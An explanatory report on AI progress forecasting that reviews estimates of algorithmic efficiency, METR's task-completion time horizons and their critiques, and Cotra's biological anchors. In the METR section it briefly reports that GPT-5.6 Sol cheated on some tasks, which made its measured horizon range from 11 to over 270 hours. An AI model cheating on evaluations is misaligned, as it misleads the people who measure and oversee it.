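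It is hard to say whether image classification is typical. Hernandez and Brown found nearly the same rate for a more accurate image classifier, but in machine translation the compute needed fell 61-fold in three years, or about 4x a year. Cotra based her own forecast mainly on the AlexNet rate, which she then lowered.

### Regression on published results

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, did not retrain old designs. They collected published results for 231 language models from 2012 to 2023, all scored on how well they predicted the text in one of three standard collections. A known scaling law relates a model's prediction error to its number of parameters, N, and the amount of text in its training data, D. To this they added the assumption that every parameter and every token counts for more with each passing year:

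error = A / (N × e^(*a*Y))^α + B / (D × e^(*d*Y))^β

Y is the number of years since a base year, and *a* and *d* are the rates at which methods improve the use of parameters and of data. Training compute is proportional to N × D, so the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency is the sum of the two rates. In the best fit, the compute requirement halves every 8.4 months, with a 95% interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. That is an efficiency gain of 2.7x a year, which people usually round to 3x.

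The interval holds only if the formula is right. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues tried about ninety versions, and when they pooled the ten that predicted held-out results best, the interval widened to between 1.5 and 17.6 months. Compute and methods improved together over the period, so it is hard to separate their effects in the regression. The regression also assumes that a model's software quality depends only on its date, as if every laboratory were equally good at any given moment. The researcher Parker Whitfill argued that, because of this assumption, the true growth rate could be as much as nine times slower. In Epoch AI's review *The least understood driver of AI progress*, one of the people who ran the regression concedes that the objection may be devastating. But when Whitfill and two colleagues made their own estimate, the central value was also 3x a year, with an interval of 2x to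 40x.

### Linking many benchmarks

Predicting text differs from the work people want AI systems to do, and on benchmarks closer to that work, the best models tend to reach almost full marks within a year or two. To deal with this, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put 179 models and 38 benchmarks on one scale. They assumed that a model's score depends on the difference between its capability and the benchmark's difficulty, so two models can be compared even if they were never tested on the same benchmark. On this scale, GPT-4 is at 1.60 and GPT-5 at 2.65, and the best models have gained 0.55 a year.

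To divide that gain between compute and software, they fitted

capability = *k* × ln(training compute) + *b*

where *k* is how much capability extra compute buys and *b* is the quality of the software. They could estimate *k* only from models of different sizes that a developer had trained by the same recipe. Three generations of Meta's Llama models, with four models in each, had enough data, and the average *k* was 0.168. With that value *b* has risen by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a fixed capability falls by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6x a year. The rest of the 0.55 corresponds to growth in training compute of about 4.5x a year, which agrees with Epoch AI's direct estimates.

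The agreement gives some confidence in the total, but how it is divided depends heavily on *k*. The first two Llama generations imply efficiency gains of 5x and 4x a year. Llama 3.1 implies 20x, because its larger versions improved less over its smaller ones, so the fit attributes more of the progress to software. Ho, Denain and colleagues distrust the Llama 3.1 figure but found no good reason to drop it. Allowing for statistical error as well, they put the range at 1x to 50x a year. These estimates come from twelve models made by one company, which is limited evidence for a rate applied to the whole industry.

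### Catching up with an earlier model

Scher (2025), in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, used the simplest method and got the highest figures. Scher works on the technical governance team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which works on risks from advanced AI. The study covers about eighty models from 2023 to 2025, using Epoch AI's compute estimates and an index that averages ten benchmarks. At every fifth point on the index, Scher identified each model that reached that score with less compute than any earlier model, then fitted a line through those models. By the median slope, the compute needed to reach a given score falls 16x a year. An average that gives more weight to the scores Scher trusted most is 57x a year.

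The slopes for individual levels run from 2x to 30,000x a year. The largest is for a level that xAI's Grok 3 reached first and Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached about a week later with far less compute. That slope reflects the large amount of compute xAI used rather than a tenfold improvement in algorithms within a week. The method also selects the model with the lowest compute estimate, so a model whose compute Epoch AI has underestimated is likely to set a record. When Scher reran the analysis without Grok 3 and another suspect model, the median stayed at 16x and the weighted average fell to 44x. After considering other research, Scher estimates 20x, with an 80% interval of 2x to 200x.

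Rohin Shah, a Google DeepMind researcher who worked on the benchmark-linking paper, objected that such scattered results show the method is unreliable, but he agreed that 3x is too low an estimate for catching up with earlier models. Scher forecast that by 29 September 2026 a model would need 20 times less compute to match the score of a DeepSeek model released a year earlier, and Shah forecast about 13 times less. They disagree more about what this reduction means. Shah thinks that later models are better prepared for the particular benchmarks, and that reasoning models work out during use things that earlier models had to learn in training.

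### Removing innovations one at a time

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues calculate, by extending their trend, that efficiency rose 22,000-fold in about a decade. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to identify the innovations responsible for such a gain. They used ablation, removing one component at a time from small modern transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, and measuring how much more compute the model then needed to reach the same error. Most components reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two. Multiplying the separate savings gave a 21.7x gain over an LSTM, the type of network that transformers replaced, but a model with all the improvements together was only 7.9x more efficient. The total stayed below 100x even after they included published estimates for innovations they couldn't test,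 such as better data.

They then trained both types of network at a range of sizes and found that the transformer's advantage grows with compute, from 7.9x at a lenient error target to 29x at a stricter one. Extending the two curves to the size of a typical notable training run in 2023 gave a gain of 352x from switching networks. A better balance between parameters and data contributed another 3.7x, and everything else 2.6x. Multiplied together, these gains come to about 3,360x since 2012, or 2.1x a year.

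The largest network in the experiments had 29 million parameters, far short of the scales in the projection, which covers about five orders of magnitude of compute. An earlier version of the analysis went to 10^23 FLOP and produced a gain of more than 20,000x. Gundlach and colleagues also warn that few people have studied how to scale LSTMs, so better settings might narrow the gap. The savings at small scale were measured, but the 3,360x gain depends on a fitted curve and the judgement that it stays straight at larger scales.

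### Why the answers differ

One common explanation is that AlexNet was an easy target. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* argues that measured progress is up to ten times faster on hard tasks, where researchers still have plenty to improve. The evidence is mixed. Hernandez and Brown found almost the same rate for the two image targets they tried, and Scher's slopes do not rise steadily with the level of capability. The estimated rate also depends on the method. Epoch AI's *Direct Approach Interactive Model*, a forecasting tool, uses a regression on computer-vision models that gives 2.5x a year, while retraining gives 1.7x. The tool then applies a "domain transfer multiplier" for the difference between vision and transformative AI. This multiplier is set by judgment because no transformative AI exists to compare.

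The gap between Scher's estimates and everyone else's owes more to the difference between matching existing models and surpassing them. To match an existing model, a developer can train a smaller one on its outputs, a technique called distillation. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the capabilities of BERT, a larger model, while using 3% of the compute, a figure that excludes the compute used to train BERT. Distillation doesn't help a developer surpass the best existing model. The timelines premise is about reaching a level that no model has reached, so 16x and 57x are the wrong rates for it, though they are relevant to how soon developers could reproduce a dangerous capability with little compute.

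Hernandez and Brown thought the bias ran the other way, toward understating the gains, because they believed the biggest savings come when researchers first make something possible. Scaling up an earlier game-playing program until it matched AlphaGo might have taken a thousand times AlphaGo's compute, and a study that starts counting from AlphaGo misses that saving. This is plausible, but the saving is hard to measure because nobody scaled up the earlier program that far.

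Scale also explains part of the difference. If transformers' efficiency advantage over LSTMs grows with the size of the training run, then growth in compute will look like a steady series of inventions. Gundlach and colleagues illustrate this with increasingly large models that share one design, a mixture-of-experts transformer, which uses only some of its specialised parts at a time. The models' efficiency rises 63% a year relative to LSTMs but stays at 2x relative to ordinary transformers. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, by researchers at the University of Chicago, reports that the largest past advances also needed a lot of compute to develop and test.

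Much of what these studies attribute to algorithms may be due to better data, and the regression on language models cannot separate the two. Epoch AI's review compares GPT-2 with DeepSeek-V3, which appeared almost six years later. At 10x a year, the newer model should be about a million times more efficient, yet the two designs are fairly similar, and the review attributes much of the gain to filtered and synthetic training text. Post-training can also add a large gain all at once, such as the roughly tenfold gain from the first reasoning models. Spread over the two and a half years that Scher studied, a gain of that size multiplies the annual rate by 2.5, but over eleven years it would multiply it by only 1.2. The regression on language models does not include post-training.

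The review's best guess is that algorithmic efficiency improves 10x a year, including gains from post-training, with an 80% interval of 2x to 50x. Its author suggests that these figures are rough and could easily change.

### From an efficiency rate to a date

Suppose training compute keeps growing 4x a year and effective compute must grow by six or nine orders of magnitude to meet the compute requirement.

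| Efficiency growth per year | Effective compute growth per year | Gap of six orders | Gap of nine orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4x | 10 years | 15 years |
| 1.7x | 6.8x | 7.2 years | 10.8 years |
| 3x | 12x | 5.6 years | 8.3 years |
| 6x | 24x | 4.3 years | 6.5 years |

Assuming an efficiency gain of 6x instead of 1.7x brings the forecast date forward by three or four years. For the smaller gap, the benchmark-linking study's range puts the date anywhere from ten years away at 1x to less than three at 50x.

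These figures treat today's gap as known, which understates the problem. Forecasters often state the compute requirement for the algorithms of a base year, as Cotra did with 2020, so the efficiency rate also determines how much of the gap has closed since then. Over the six years to 2026, efficiency growth of 1.7x a year would make compute 24 times as effective, 3x would make it 729 times as effective, and 6x about 47,000 times. The present level of effective compute is therefore uncertain by more than three orders of magnitude, even if Epoch AI's figures for training compute are exactly right.

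All of this also assumes that gains in compute and efficiency multiply. Hernandez and Brown multiplied a 300,000x rise in the compute of the largest runs between 2012 and 2018 by a 25x gain in efficiency to get a combined gain of 7.5 million x, in a section they describe as more speculative than the rest of their paper. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues used the same method to estimate a combined gain of 22 billion x since 2014, but noted that their data contain no observed efficiency gain as large as 10,000x.

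Multiplying compute by algorithmic efficiency is correct if a better method saves the same proportion of compute at every scale. On a graph of capability against the logarithm of compute, such a method shifts the whole line left without changing its slope. Ho, Denain and colleagues assume this because they have too little data to test it. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues tried formulas in which the slope changes over time, and these predicted held-out results about as well as their preferred formula, so the published scores can't show whether the slope is constant. The LSTM experiments are the most direct evidence against a constant slope.

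The usual formula for capability is C = A × T, where A is the quality of the algorithms and T is the training compute. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) gives an extreme alternative, C = min(A, T) × T, in which better algorithms help only while there is enough compute to exploit them. The paper treats the ablation results as conclusive evidence against the usual formula, but the networks tested, with 29 million parameters, are too small to support that conclusion. It also offers another reading, that researchers developed methods suited to large scale because they expected to have the compute.

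The two formulas give similar dates while compute grows quickly. If algorithms are already ahead, the alternative formula reduces to T × T. With compute growing 4x a year, it then gives growth of 16x a year and closes a gap of six orders of magnitude in five years, compared with 5.6 years for the usual formula with 3x efficiency growth. If compute growth drops to 1.5x a year, the usual formula gives 4.5x a year and closes the gap in nine years, while the alternative gives 2.25x a year and takes seventeen. A forecaster who models a slowdown in compute but keeps efficiency growing at 3x a year is therefore assuming the usual formula.

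## Measured growth in the length of tasks AI can complete

Forecasters who rely on training compute and algorithmic efficiency have to assume how much ability these inputs will produce. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a non-profit in Berkeley, California, measures ability more directly, by testing how long a task an AI system can handle. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced METR's method of estimating a model's 50% time horizon. The horizon is measured in human working time, not in how long the model takes or can run unattended. According to METR's results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, AI agents are usually several times faster than people at tasks they can complete.

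### From passes and failures to a horizon

METR's current task suite, Time Horizon 1.1, was released in January 2026 and contains 228 tasks, up from 170 in the first suite. Sixty-six are single steps that take a person half a minute at most, such as picking the shell script from a list of four files. Another 157 come from HCAST, a collection of software, machine learning and cybersecurity tasks that take between a minute and about thirty hours. The last five are machine learning research problems that METR estimates take a person eight hours each. In the middle of the range, a person needs about nine minutes to fix a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation, and about an hour to write a script that converts data from one format to another. Every task is self-contained, and a program scores the result.

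METR estimates the length of a task by paying professionals, who average about five years of relevant experience, to attempt it while being timed. It takes the geometric mean of the successful times, so a task that one person finished in one hour and another in four counts as two hours. For its first suite of tasks, METR recorded more than 800 attempts totaling 2,529 hours.

METR ignores the contractors' failed attempts when it estimates how long a task takes. Kwa and colleagues say the contractors often failed for reasons that don't apply to an AI system, partly because the pay scheme rewarded guessing quickly or giving up early. They accept that ignoring failures probably makes the longest tasks look shorter than they are, since on many of those tasks more than half the attempts failed. When they calculated a horizon for the contractors by the same method as for the models, they got only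 about an hour and a half, which they regard as artificially low because METR was paying the contractors to work for up to eight hours.

Each AI model works inside a scaffold, a program that lets it run commands on a computer, and has the same tools as the contractors. METR makes six to eight attempts at each task and counts each one as a success or a failure. It then fits a curve to the model's results:

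P(success) = 1 / (1 + (*t* / *h*)^β)

Here *t* is the length of the task, *h* is the model's horizon, and β sets how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. METR chooses the values of *h* and β that make the observed successes and failures most likely, and gives each task in a large family of similar tasks less weight. When *t* equals *h* the formula gives one half, so *h* is the 50% horizon. For any other success rate *p*, rearranging the formula gives

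horizon at *p* = *h* × (1/*p* − 1)^(1/β)

If a model has *h* = 60 minutes and β = 1, the curve predicts 50% success on one-hour tasks, 80% on 15-minute tasks and 20% on four-hour tasks, so the model's 80% horizon is 15 minutes. If β were 0.6, the 50% horizon would still be an hour, but the 80% horizon would be six minutes.

Kwa and colleagues found that 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than 50% horizons and doubled at almost the same rate. The ratio has since grown for the strongest models. Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, has a 50% horizon of about twelve hours and an 80% horizon of about seventy minutes.

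At its 50% horizon, a model may reliably complete some tasks and reliably fail others, rather than succeeding in half its attempts at each. METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third of tasks that take a person 90 minutes to three hours, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A user therefore can't count on getting a good result by retrying a failed task.

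The successes and failures are measured, and so are most of the task lengths. The horizon is fitted to them.

### Doubling times

METR estimates the doubling time by fitting a straight line to the logarithm of horizon against release date, using the models that were the best of their day. In Kwa and colleagues' data, the horizon rose from two seconds for GPT-2 in 2019 to 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3 in 2025, doubling every 207 days (95% interval 166 to 240 days). Kwa and colleagues trust this rate more than the horizon of any single model, because if the suite contains unusually easy tasks of some length, every model's horizon rises together and the slope hardly changes.

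The trend's slope changes with the starting year, as METR's comparison of its two task suites shows. The last two columns of this table use the newer suite's rates. The wait is the time from the release of Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, with a horizon of 320 minutes, until a model reaches a horizon of 167 hours, or one working month.

| Models included | Doubling time, first suite (95% interval) | Doubling time, Time Horizon 1.1 | Growth per year | Wait for a one-month horizon |
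|---|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days (162–223) | 196 days | 3.6x | 2.7 years |
| Since 2023 | 165 days (129–211) | 131 days (107–161) | 6.9x | 1.8 years |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 17x | 1.2 years |

The wait for a one-month horizon differs by a year and a half depending on the period chosen. For a horizon of 2,000 hours, a working year, the waits are 4.6, 3.1 and 2.1 years. All three fits assume exponential growth, which described the data up to March 2025 much better than linear or hyperbolic growth.

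Kwa prefers the trend measured over the longest period. In a 2026 note for METR answering critics, he calls its doubling time of six to seven months, and the one-month horizon it implies for about 2030, the paper's most important estimates. The original paper also reported a faster rate from 2024 onwards, but with low confidence because only seven models supported it. The faster growth has since continued. *METR time horizons now 10x year*, a post on the forum LessWrong, puts recent growth at about 10x a year, against about 3x before 2024, but predicts a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027. The fitted trends can't show which period the future will resemble, so forecasters have to judge that.

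The choice of tasks also affects the measured growth rate. METR removed 15 tasks from the first suite, added 73 and revised 53. The new suite lowered the horizons of two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised GPT-5's by 55%, which shortened the doubling time since 2023 by a fifth. METR attributes the change mainly to the tasks and to random variation between runs. It had no rigid rule for selecting tasks, and thinks the new ones probably come from a slightly different distribution of difficulty.

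The figures in the table also predate a correction. Until 3 March 2026, METR's calculation included a penalty on large values of β, which flattened every model's curve. The statistician Alexander Barry explains in an analysis for METR (2026) that flatter curves raised the 50% horizons of strong models and lowered those of weak ones. Removing the penalty cut recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%, or about a third of a doubling. The horizon rose from 3.6 to 320 minutes, about six and a half doublings, between the GPT-4 version of November 2023 and Claude Opus 4.5, so the correction probably lengthens the 89-day doubling time by only a few days.

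### Human time as a measure of difficulty

METR reports time horizons in hours, so their accuracy depends on the human completion times behind them. In the current suite, 29% of the tasks have no valid human timing, and an expert set the time instead. The share is much larger among tasks that METR rates at eight hours or more, where it timed people on only 5 of 31.

Barry estimates that 80% of individual timings fall within a factor of about three of the task's true length, and 80% of expert estimates within a factor of four. The tasks rated longest are therefore probably rated that way partly because someone overestimated them, which inflates the horizons of the strongest models. Barry's rough correction reduces Claude Opus 4.6's horizon by 25–40%, to between seven and nine hours, but he stresses how uncertain it is. The correction makes little difference to models before Claude Opus 4.5,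 so the errors mostly affect the latest points, which contribute to the steep trend since 2024.

Ignoring failed attempts, by contrast, makes long tasks look too short. Nobody knows which bias is larger. Kwa says his colleague Tom Cunningham warned that if METR has systematically overestimated or underestimated the length of long tasks, it may also have misjudged how much progress accelerated in 2025.

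Even if human task times were measured perfectly, tasks that take people longer might not be harder for AI systems. METR's curve assumes that difficulty rises linearly with the logarithm of human time, so each tenfold increase in time adds the same amount of difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian (2026) tested this assumption in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, using METR's data for 228 tasks and 26 AI models. They replaced the straight line between log time and difficulty with a flexible curve that never falls and is the same for every model. In a second version, they also estimated each task's difficulty individually from its human time, related tasks and the results of every model that had attempted it.

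Both versions gave a curve that is nearly straight over most of the range but almost flat between 2 and 30 minutes. In that stretch, a task that takes people ten times as long is hardly any harder for the models. Advancing from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than advancing from 30 minutes to five hours, although the two advances look the same on METR's chart.

To check that the flexible curve wasn't just fitting noise, Nguyen and Fithian divided the 79 task families into five groups and predicted the results in each group from the other four. Both versions of the curve did better on all twelve accuracy measures than a straight-line model, which was slightly better than METR's. Most of the improvement came from GPT-4-era models, with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes. The old and new curves nearly coincide for the strongest models, so the correction has little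 effect on the 2026 horizons.

Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute that the horizon has grown exponentially. Their second version gives each model an ability score, with no units of time, based on its performance across the whole suite. After rescaling, these scores match METR's published horizons almost exactly (R² = 0.996), more closely than their own improved horizons do. METR's straight line therefore seems to be a good record of growth in general ability on these tasks, but the conversion of that ability into hours is less secure.

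A forecast of when a model will reach a one-month horizon depends on the conversion between difficulty and task length holding far beyond the longest task in the suite. Nguyen and Fithian see no reason to expect this nearly straight relation to continue for tasks longer than thirty hours. If difficulty stops rising with length, a small gain in ability would bring a very long horizon, and if it rises more steeply, the horizon would lag behind the trend.

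Earlier critics focused on how few tasks determine each horizon. *How to game the METR plot*, a LessWrong post from December 2025, points out that the first suite had only 14 tasks of between one and four hours, the range that the best models of 2025 had reached. Because METR had published the topics of the tasks, a company could raise its models' horizons by training them on similar tasks, perhaps without meaning to. Barry later recalculated the horizons using only the tasks METR had kept private. Most changed by 5–10%, but Claude Opus 4.6's fell from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes, almost entirely because it had done very well on the five public research problems. Anthropic told METR it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and Barry suspects that the model is simply good at problems of that kind.

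The method can also give a better model a shorter 50% horizon. Models occasionally fail tasks that should be trivial, and these failures flatten METR's curve. Barry altered Claude Opus 4.6's results so that it passed every task shorter than 15 minutes. The altered model is strictly better than the real one, yet its 50% horizon falls from twelve hours to nine, while its 80% horizon almost doubles. Other reasonable curves he tried lowered recent 50% horizons by up to 35% and raised 80% horizons by up to 100%. These changes stayed within METR's published intervals, which are very wide.

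*You're gonna need a bigger boat*, another LessWrong post, argues that such wide intervals hide obvious differences. The intervals for GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet overlap substantially, although Claude 3.5 Sonnet came out fifteen months later and was clearly more capable. Kwa replies that the errors in the estimates for different models are correlated, so comparisons between two models are somewhat more precise than the separate intervals suggest. He agrees that it makes little sense to care whether a model is 10% or 20% ahead of the previous best.

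The 80% horizons are in more doubt. Moss (2026), in *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, claims that they are wrong by an order of magnitude. Barry replied that Moss's method of calculating them was correct, but that Barry's own model, using the same method, had given values about twice METR's for recent systems, mostly within the margin of uncertainty. Kwa describes the 80% figure as something of an afterthought. METR fits only two numbers per model, so a change in performance on long, hard tasks can shift the estimate for short ones.

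### The ceiling at about 16 hours

METR can place a model on its scale only if the suite includes some tasks that the model usually fails, and the suite has fewer such tasks as models improve. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) called the enlarged suite nearly saturated within weeks of its release. The journalist Timothy Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, notes that METR's interval for Claude Opus 4.6 runs from 5 to 66 hours, and quotes METR's David Rein: "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." On 8 May 2026, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, with a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the current tasks.

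In June, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and found that the result depended on how it treated attempts in which the model had cheated.

| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | none given |

METR does not consider any of these figures a robust measurement. Discarding the attempts left it with no data on several of the long tasks that would have been most informative. The highest figure is at least 24 times the lowest, or more than four and a half doublings. That is over a year of progress if task length doubles every 89 days, and about two and a half years if it doubles every 196 days. This one scoring decision therefore matters more than all of Barry's alternative curves.

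METR has not added a model to its chart since Mythos Preview. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026) projects when horizons will reach a working day, week, month and year. It follows METR's rule of omitting models with horizons above 16 hours from the fitted line. The rule excludes horizons too long for METR's task suite to measure reliably, but it also means the line can't show any acceleration above 16 hours.

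METR worked inside Anthropic from August to October 2026, with access to unreleased models, and published a report on 5 November. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) gives the main result, that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast in October 2026 as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. On the index of benchmark results that Anthropic uses, the acceleration was 1.9x, with a 95% interval of 1.5x to 2.8x. These results are newer than anything on the time horizon chart, but they measure something different.

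Some of that evidence is not public. The unreleased models make it hard to argue that there was a single jump at Mythos and no lasting change of pace. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi observes that someone who looked only at released models could still argue this. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful, saying it could help other developers. METR warns that the index covers tasks that are easy to check, and so may exaggerate the real improvement, and that growth between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow.

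### From the suite to real work

A long time horizon on METR's task suite would lend little support to the timelines premise if models could do long tasks only when a program can check the answer. Kwa and colleagues list ways their tasks are easier than ordinary work. A program scores them, they involve no other people, few require careful use of limited resources, few carry a penalty for a single mistake, and the environment seldom changes on its own. Nathan Witkin argues in *Against the METR graph* that the tasks are so contrived, and the people timed doing them so few and unrepresentative, that the chart provides almost no evidence about whether AI will replace knowledge workers.

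In one of three checks on how far their results carry over, Kwa and colleagues applied their method to SWE-bench Verified, a set of real problems from public software projects. The horizon doubled about every 70 days, compared with 143 days for models from 2024 on their own suite. They attributed some of the difference to engineers' time estimates for SWE-bench, which probably understated how long newcomers would need for the easiest problems.

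"Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks" scored its longer tasks on 16 kinds of "messiness", such as whether the task is novel or takes place in a changing environment. Models did worse on messier tasks than on tidier ones of the same length, but they improved at a similar rate on both. Messiness would then make a forecast date later without slowing the trend.

In the third check, models tried to resolve five recent issues from one of METR's software projects, and the project's maintainers graded the results as they would a colleague's. Outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the maintainers to do the same work. One issue required adding simple comments to ten files. A maintainer finished it in five minutes and a contractor in 93, while the models failed about thirty times in a row.

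The models' success rates were consistent with the contractors' times and much lower than expected from the maintainers' times. A two-hour horizon therefore means two hours of work for a newcomer, which someone who knows the project could finish in as little as 7 to 24 minutes. But the comparison covered only a handful of issues from one project, and the strongest of the three models was OpenAI's o1.

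If that gap stays constant, it changes a forecast relatively little. A factor of 5 to 18 is between 2.3 and 4.2 doublings, so reaching a given horizon by maintainers' standards would take an extra 1.2 to 2.2 years at the 196-day rate and seven months to a year at the 89-day rate. Kwa and colleagues make the same point about o1, calculating that halving its horizon would delay a one-month horizon by only 0.6 years, while doubling the doubling time would delay it by 4.8 years. A large constant error in the horizon therefore affects a forecast much less than a gap that widens every year.

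METR's 2025 follow-up study of other domains, by Kwa and Vincent Cheng, found that horizons in mathematics were similar to those in software, but horizons for tasks that require a model to use a computer by sight were 40 to 100 times shorter. If horizons double every 196 days, computer use is about three years behind software. Kwa also estimates that Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real world is about two minutes. METR reports that horizons in the other domains are also growing exponentially, at similar rates.

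In some fields the time horizon makes little sense as a metric. Kwa and Cheng found only a weak relation in video understanding between how long a task takes people and whether AI succeeds at it, and concluded that the metric was unsound there. Mertens and colleagues, who in 2026 collected thousands of workers' evaluations of AI on tasks from the labour market, also found that human time was a poor predictor of success. Nguyen and Fithian, who report both results, find the relation strong for METR's software tasks as a whole. In its SWE-Lancer benchmark of paid freelance programming, however, OpenAI found that the price of a job, which should roughly reflect the hours it takes, did not predict whether a model could do it, and Kwa says he still doesn't know why.

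*Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) shows that the method also works on another kind of well-defined problem, mathematical programming puzzles. Using a different formula for how success declines with task length barely changes the ranking of the models and gives horizons of the same order of magnitude. But the horizons depend on the family of tasks and on the people whose solving times are used, so the paper treats them as summaries of one benchmark.

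Agents' performance dropped substantially when METR's reviewers judged their work as a whole instead of relying on automatic tests, so passing the tests is a weaker standard than producing work an employer could use. In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus argues that 50% success is a low bar for reliability and that METR's task suite has plenty of room left at 80%. Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at 80% is seventy minutes, which supports his point. METR can't yet measure much higher success rates, because a 99% horizon would take about 300 highly varied tasks in each range of lengths, with almost no errors in the tasks themselves.

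METR has started to test models on the NanoGPT speedrun, an existing contest in which volunteers try to train a small language model as fast as possible. By 2026 they had cut the time from about 45 minutes to under two. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes how METR compares what people and AI agents spend to get the same improvement. People need about 16 hours of work, or roughly $2,500, to make training 1% faster. METR calls the budget at which people and an agent are equally cost-effective the expenditure horizon. It gave six models up to $10,000 a run, and their expenditure horizons ranged from zero to $3,300. GPT-5.5 made training about 1% faster and Claude Opus 4.8 about 1.5%, while GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 made no real progress.

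This result is compatible with the time horizons, because GPT-5's is about three and a half hours and each 1% here takes a person sixteen hours. But the people spent most of those hours on ideas that didn't work, and a suite of solvable tasks includes little work of that kind.

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Ramez Naam uses data from OpenAI and Google on their own staff's use of AI to argue that horizons on real research work are much shorter than METR's chart implies, and that the gap is growing. At 80% success, OpenAI's internal horizon grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than METR's trend would predict. If he is right, the constant correction that was enough for messy tasks in 2025 no longer is, and dates read off the chart are too early, with larger errors for longer forecasts.

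Four months is a short period for measuring a growth rate, though. The data come from the companies themselves, and Naam has nothing comparable from Anthropic. The tasks also aren't fixed, unlike those in METR's suite. Employees may well give a better model harder work, which would hold down its success rate even as its ability rose. Settling the matter would require testing successive models repeatedly on the same sample of real work, and timing people on that work too.

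## Biological comparisons and the compute that transformative AI would need

Nobody had trained a transformative model when Ajeya Cotra and her successors made their forecasts, so they could not estimate the compute requirement from earlier cases. Cotra's *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020) started from the human brain, the one working example of general intelligence.

Cotra tried to estimate when an AI project could first afford to train a single model that would be transformative when run in many copies. She estimated the compute this would take with 2020 algorithms, then lowered the figure for later years to account for more efficient algorithms. The estimate depends on what counts as training a brain. Counting one person growing up gives about 10^24 FLOP, close to what developers were already using to train a single model in 2020, while counting the whole evolution of nervous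 systems gives about 10^41 FLOP. Cotra calculated six such estimates, her biological anchors, and divided her probability among them.

### The computation in a brain

Five of the six anchors depend on how fast a brain computes. A brain has between 10^14 and 10^15 synapses, the connections between neurons, and each passes on a signal between 0.1 and 2 times a second. Multiplying these gives 10^13 to 2 × 10^15 signals a second. Neuroscientists have measured both the number of synapses and the signal rate, though only by sampling small parts of brains.

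Much less data supports the next step, which is to estimate how many FLOP a computer would need to do the work of one signal at one synapse. That depends on which details of a synapse matter to thinking. In a 2020 report for Open Philanthropy, *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, Carlsmith used 1 to 100 FLOP per signal, which gives a range of roughly 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP per second. About half of that spread comes from the biological measurements and half from the conversion into FLOP. He thought 10^15 was more likely than not to be enough, and gave less than a 10% chance that a computer would need more than 10^21.

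Cotra's central estimate of the brain's computation is 10^15 FLOP per second. She assumed that a transformative model would need ten times as much, because she judged the designs of 2020 to be less efficient than brains. She measured the model's computation per "subjective second", the time in which a model processes as much data as a person handles in one second. A language model processes three or four words in a subjective second.

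### The six anchors

The table gives Cotra's median for each anchor and the weight she put on it, in order of size. The weights come from Epoch AI's *Grokking Bioanchors*, a guide to her report. (The guide gives 10^32 for the short horizon and 10^37 for the long one, slightly different from Cotra's own text.)

| Anchor | What has to match | Median FLOP | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | A brain's computation from birth to 32 | 10^28 | 5% |
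| Short-horizon network | A brain-sized network, with a horizon of 1 second to 17 minutes | 10^31 | 15% |
| Genome | A network with as many parameters as the genome has bytes, and a horizon of 1 to 32 years | 3 × 10^33 | 10% |
| Medium-horizon network | A brain-sized network, with a horizon of 17 minutes to 12 days | 3 × 10^34 | 30% |
| Long-horizon network | A brain-sized network, with a horizon of 12 days to 32 years | 10^38 | 20% |
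| Evolution | All computation by nervous systems since the first neurons | 10^41 | 10% |
| None of these | Far more than any of the above | not given | 10% |

The lifetime anchor is the simplest. A person of 32 has lived for about a billion seconds, and at 10^15 FLOP per second that makes 10^24 FLOP, only about ten times what DeepMind used to train AlphaStar, which plays the video game StarCraft. Cotra thought this was far too low, because machines seldom match the efficiency of their natural counterparts, and because if so little compute were enough, somebody would probably have trained a transformative model already and made a fortune. She raised the figure to 10^27 to allow for crude designs, then to 10^28 after lowering the probability of the smallest totals. Her judgement therefore added a factor of 10,000 to the biological estimate.

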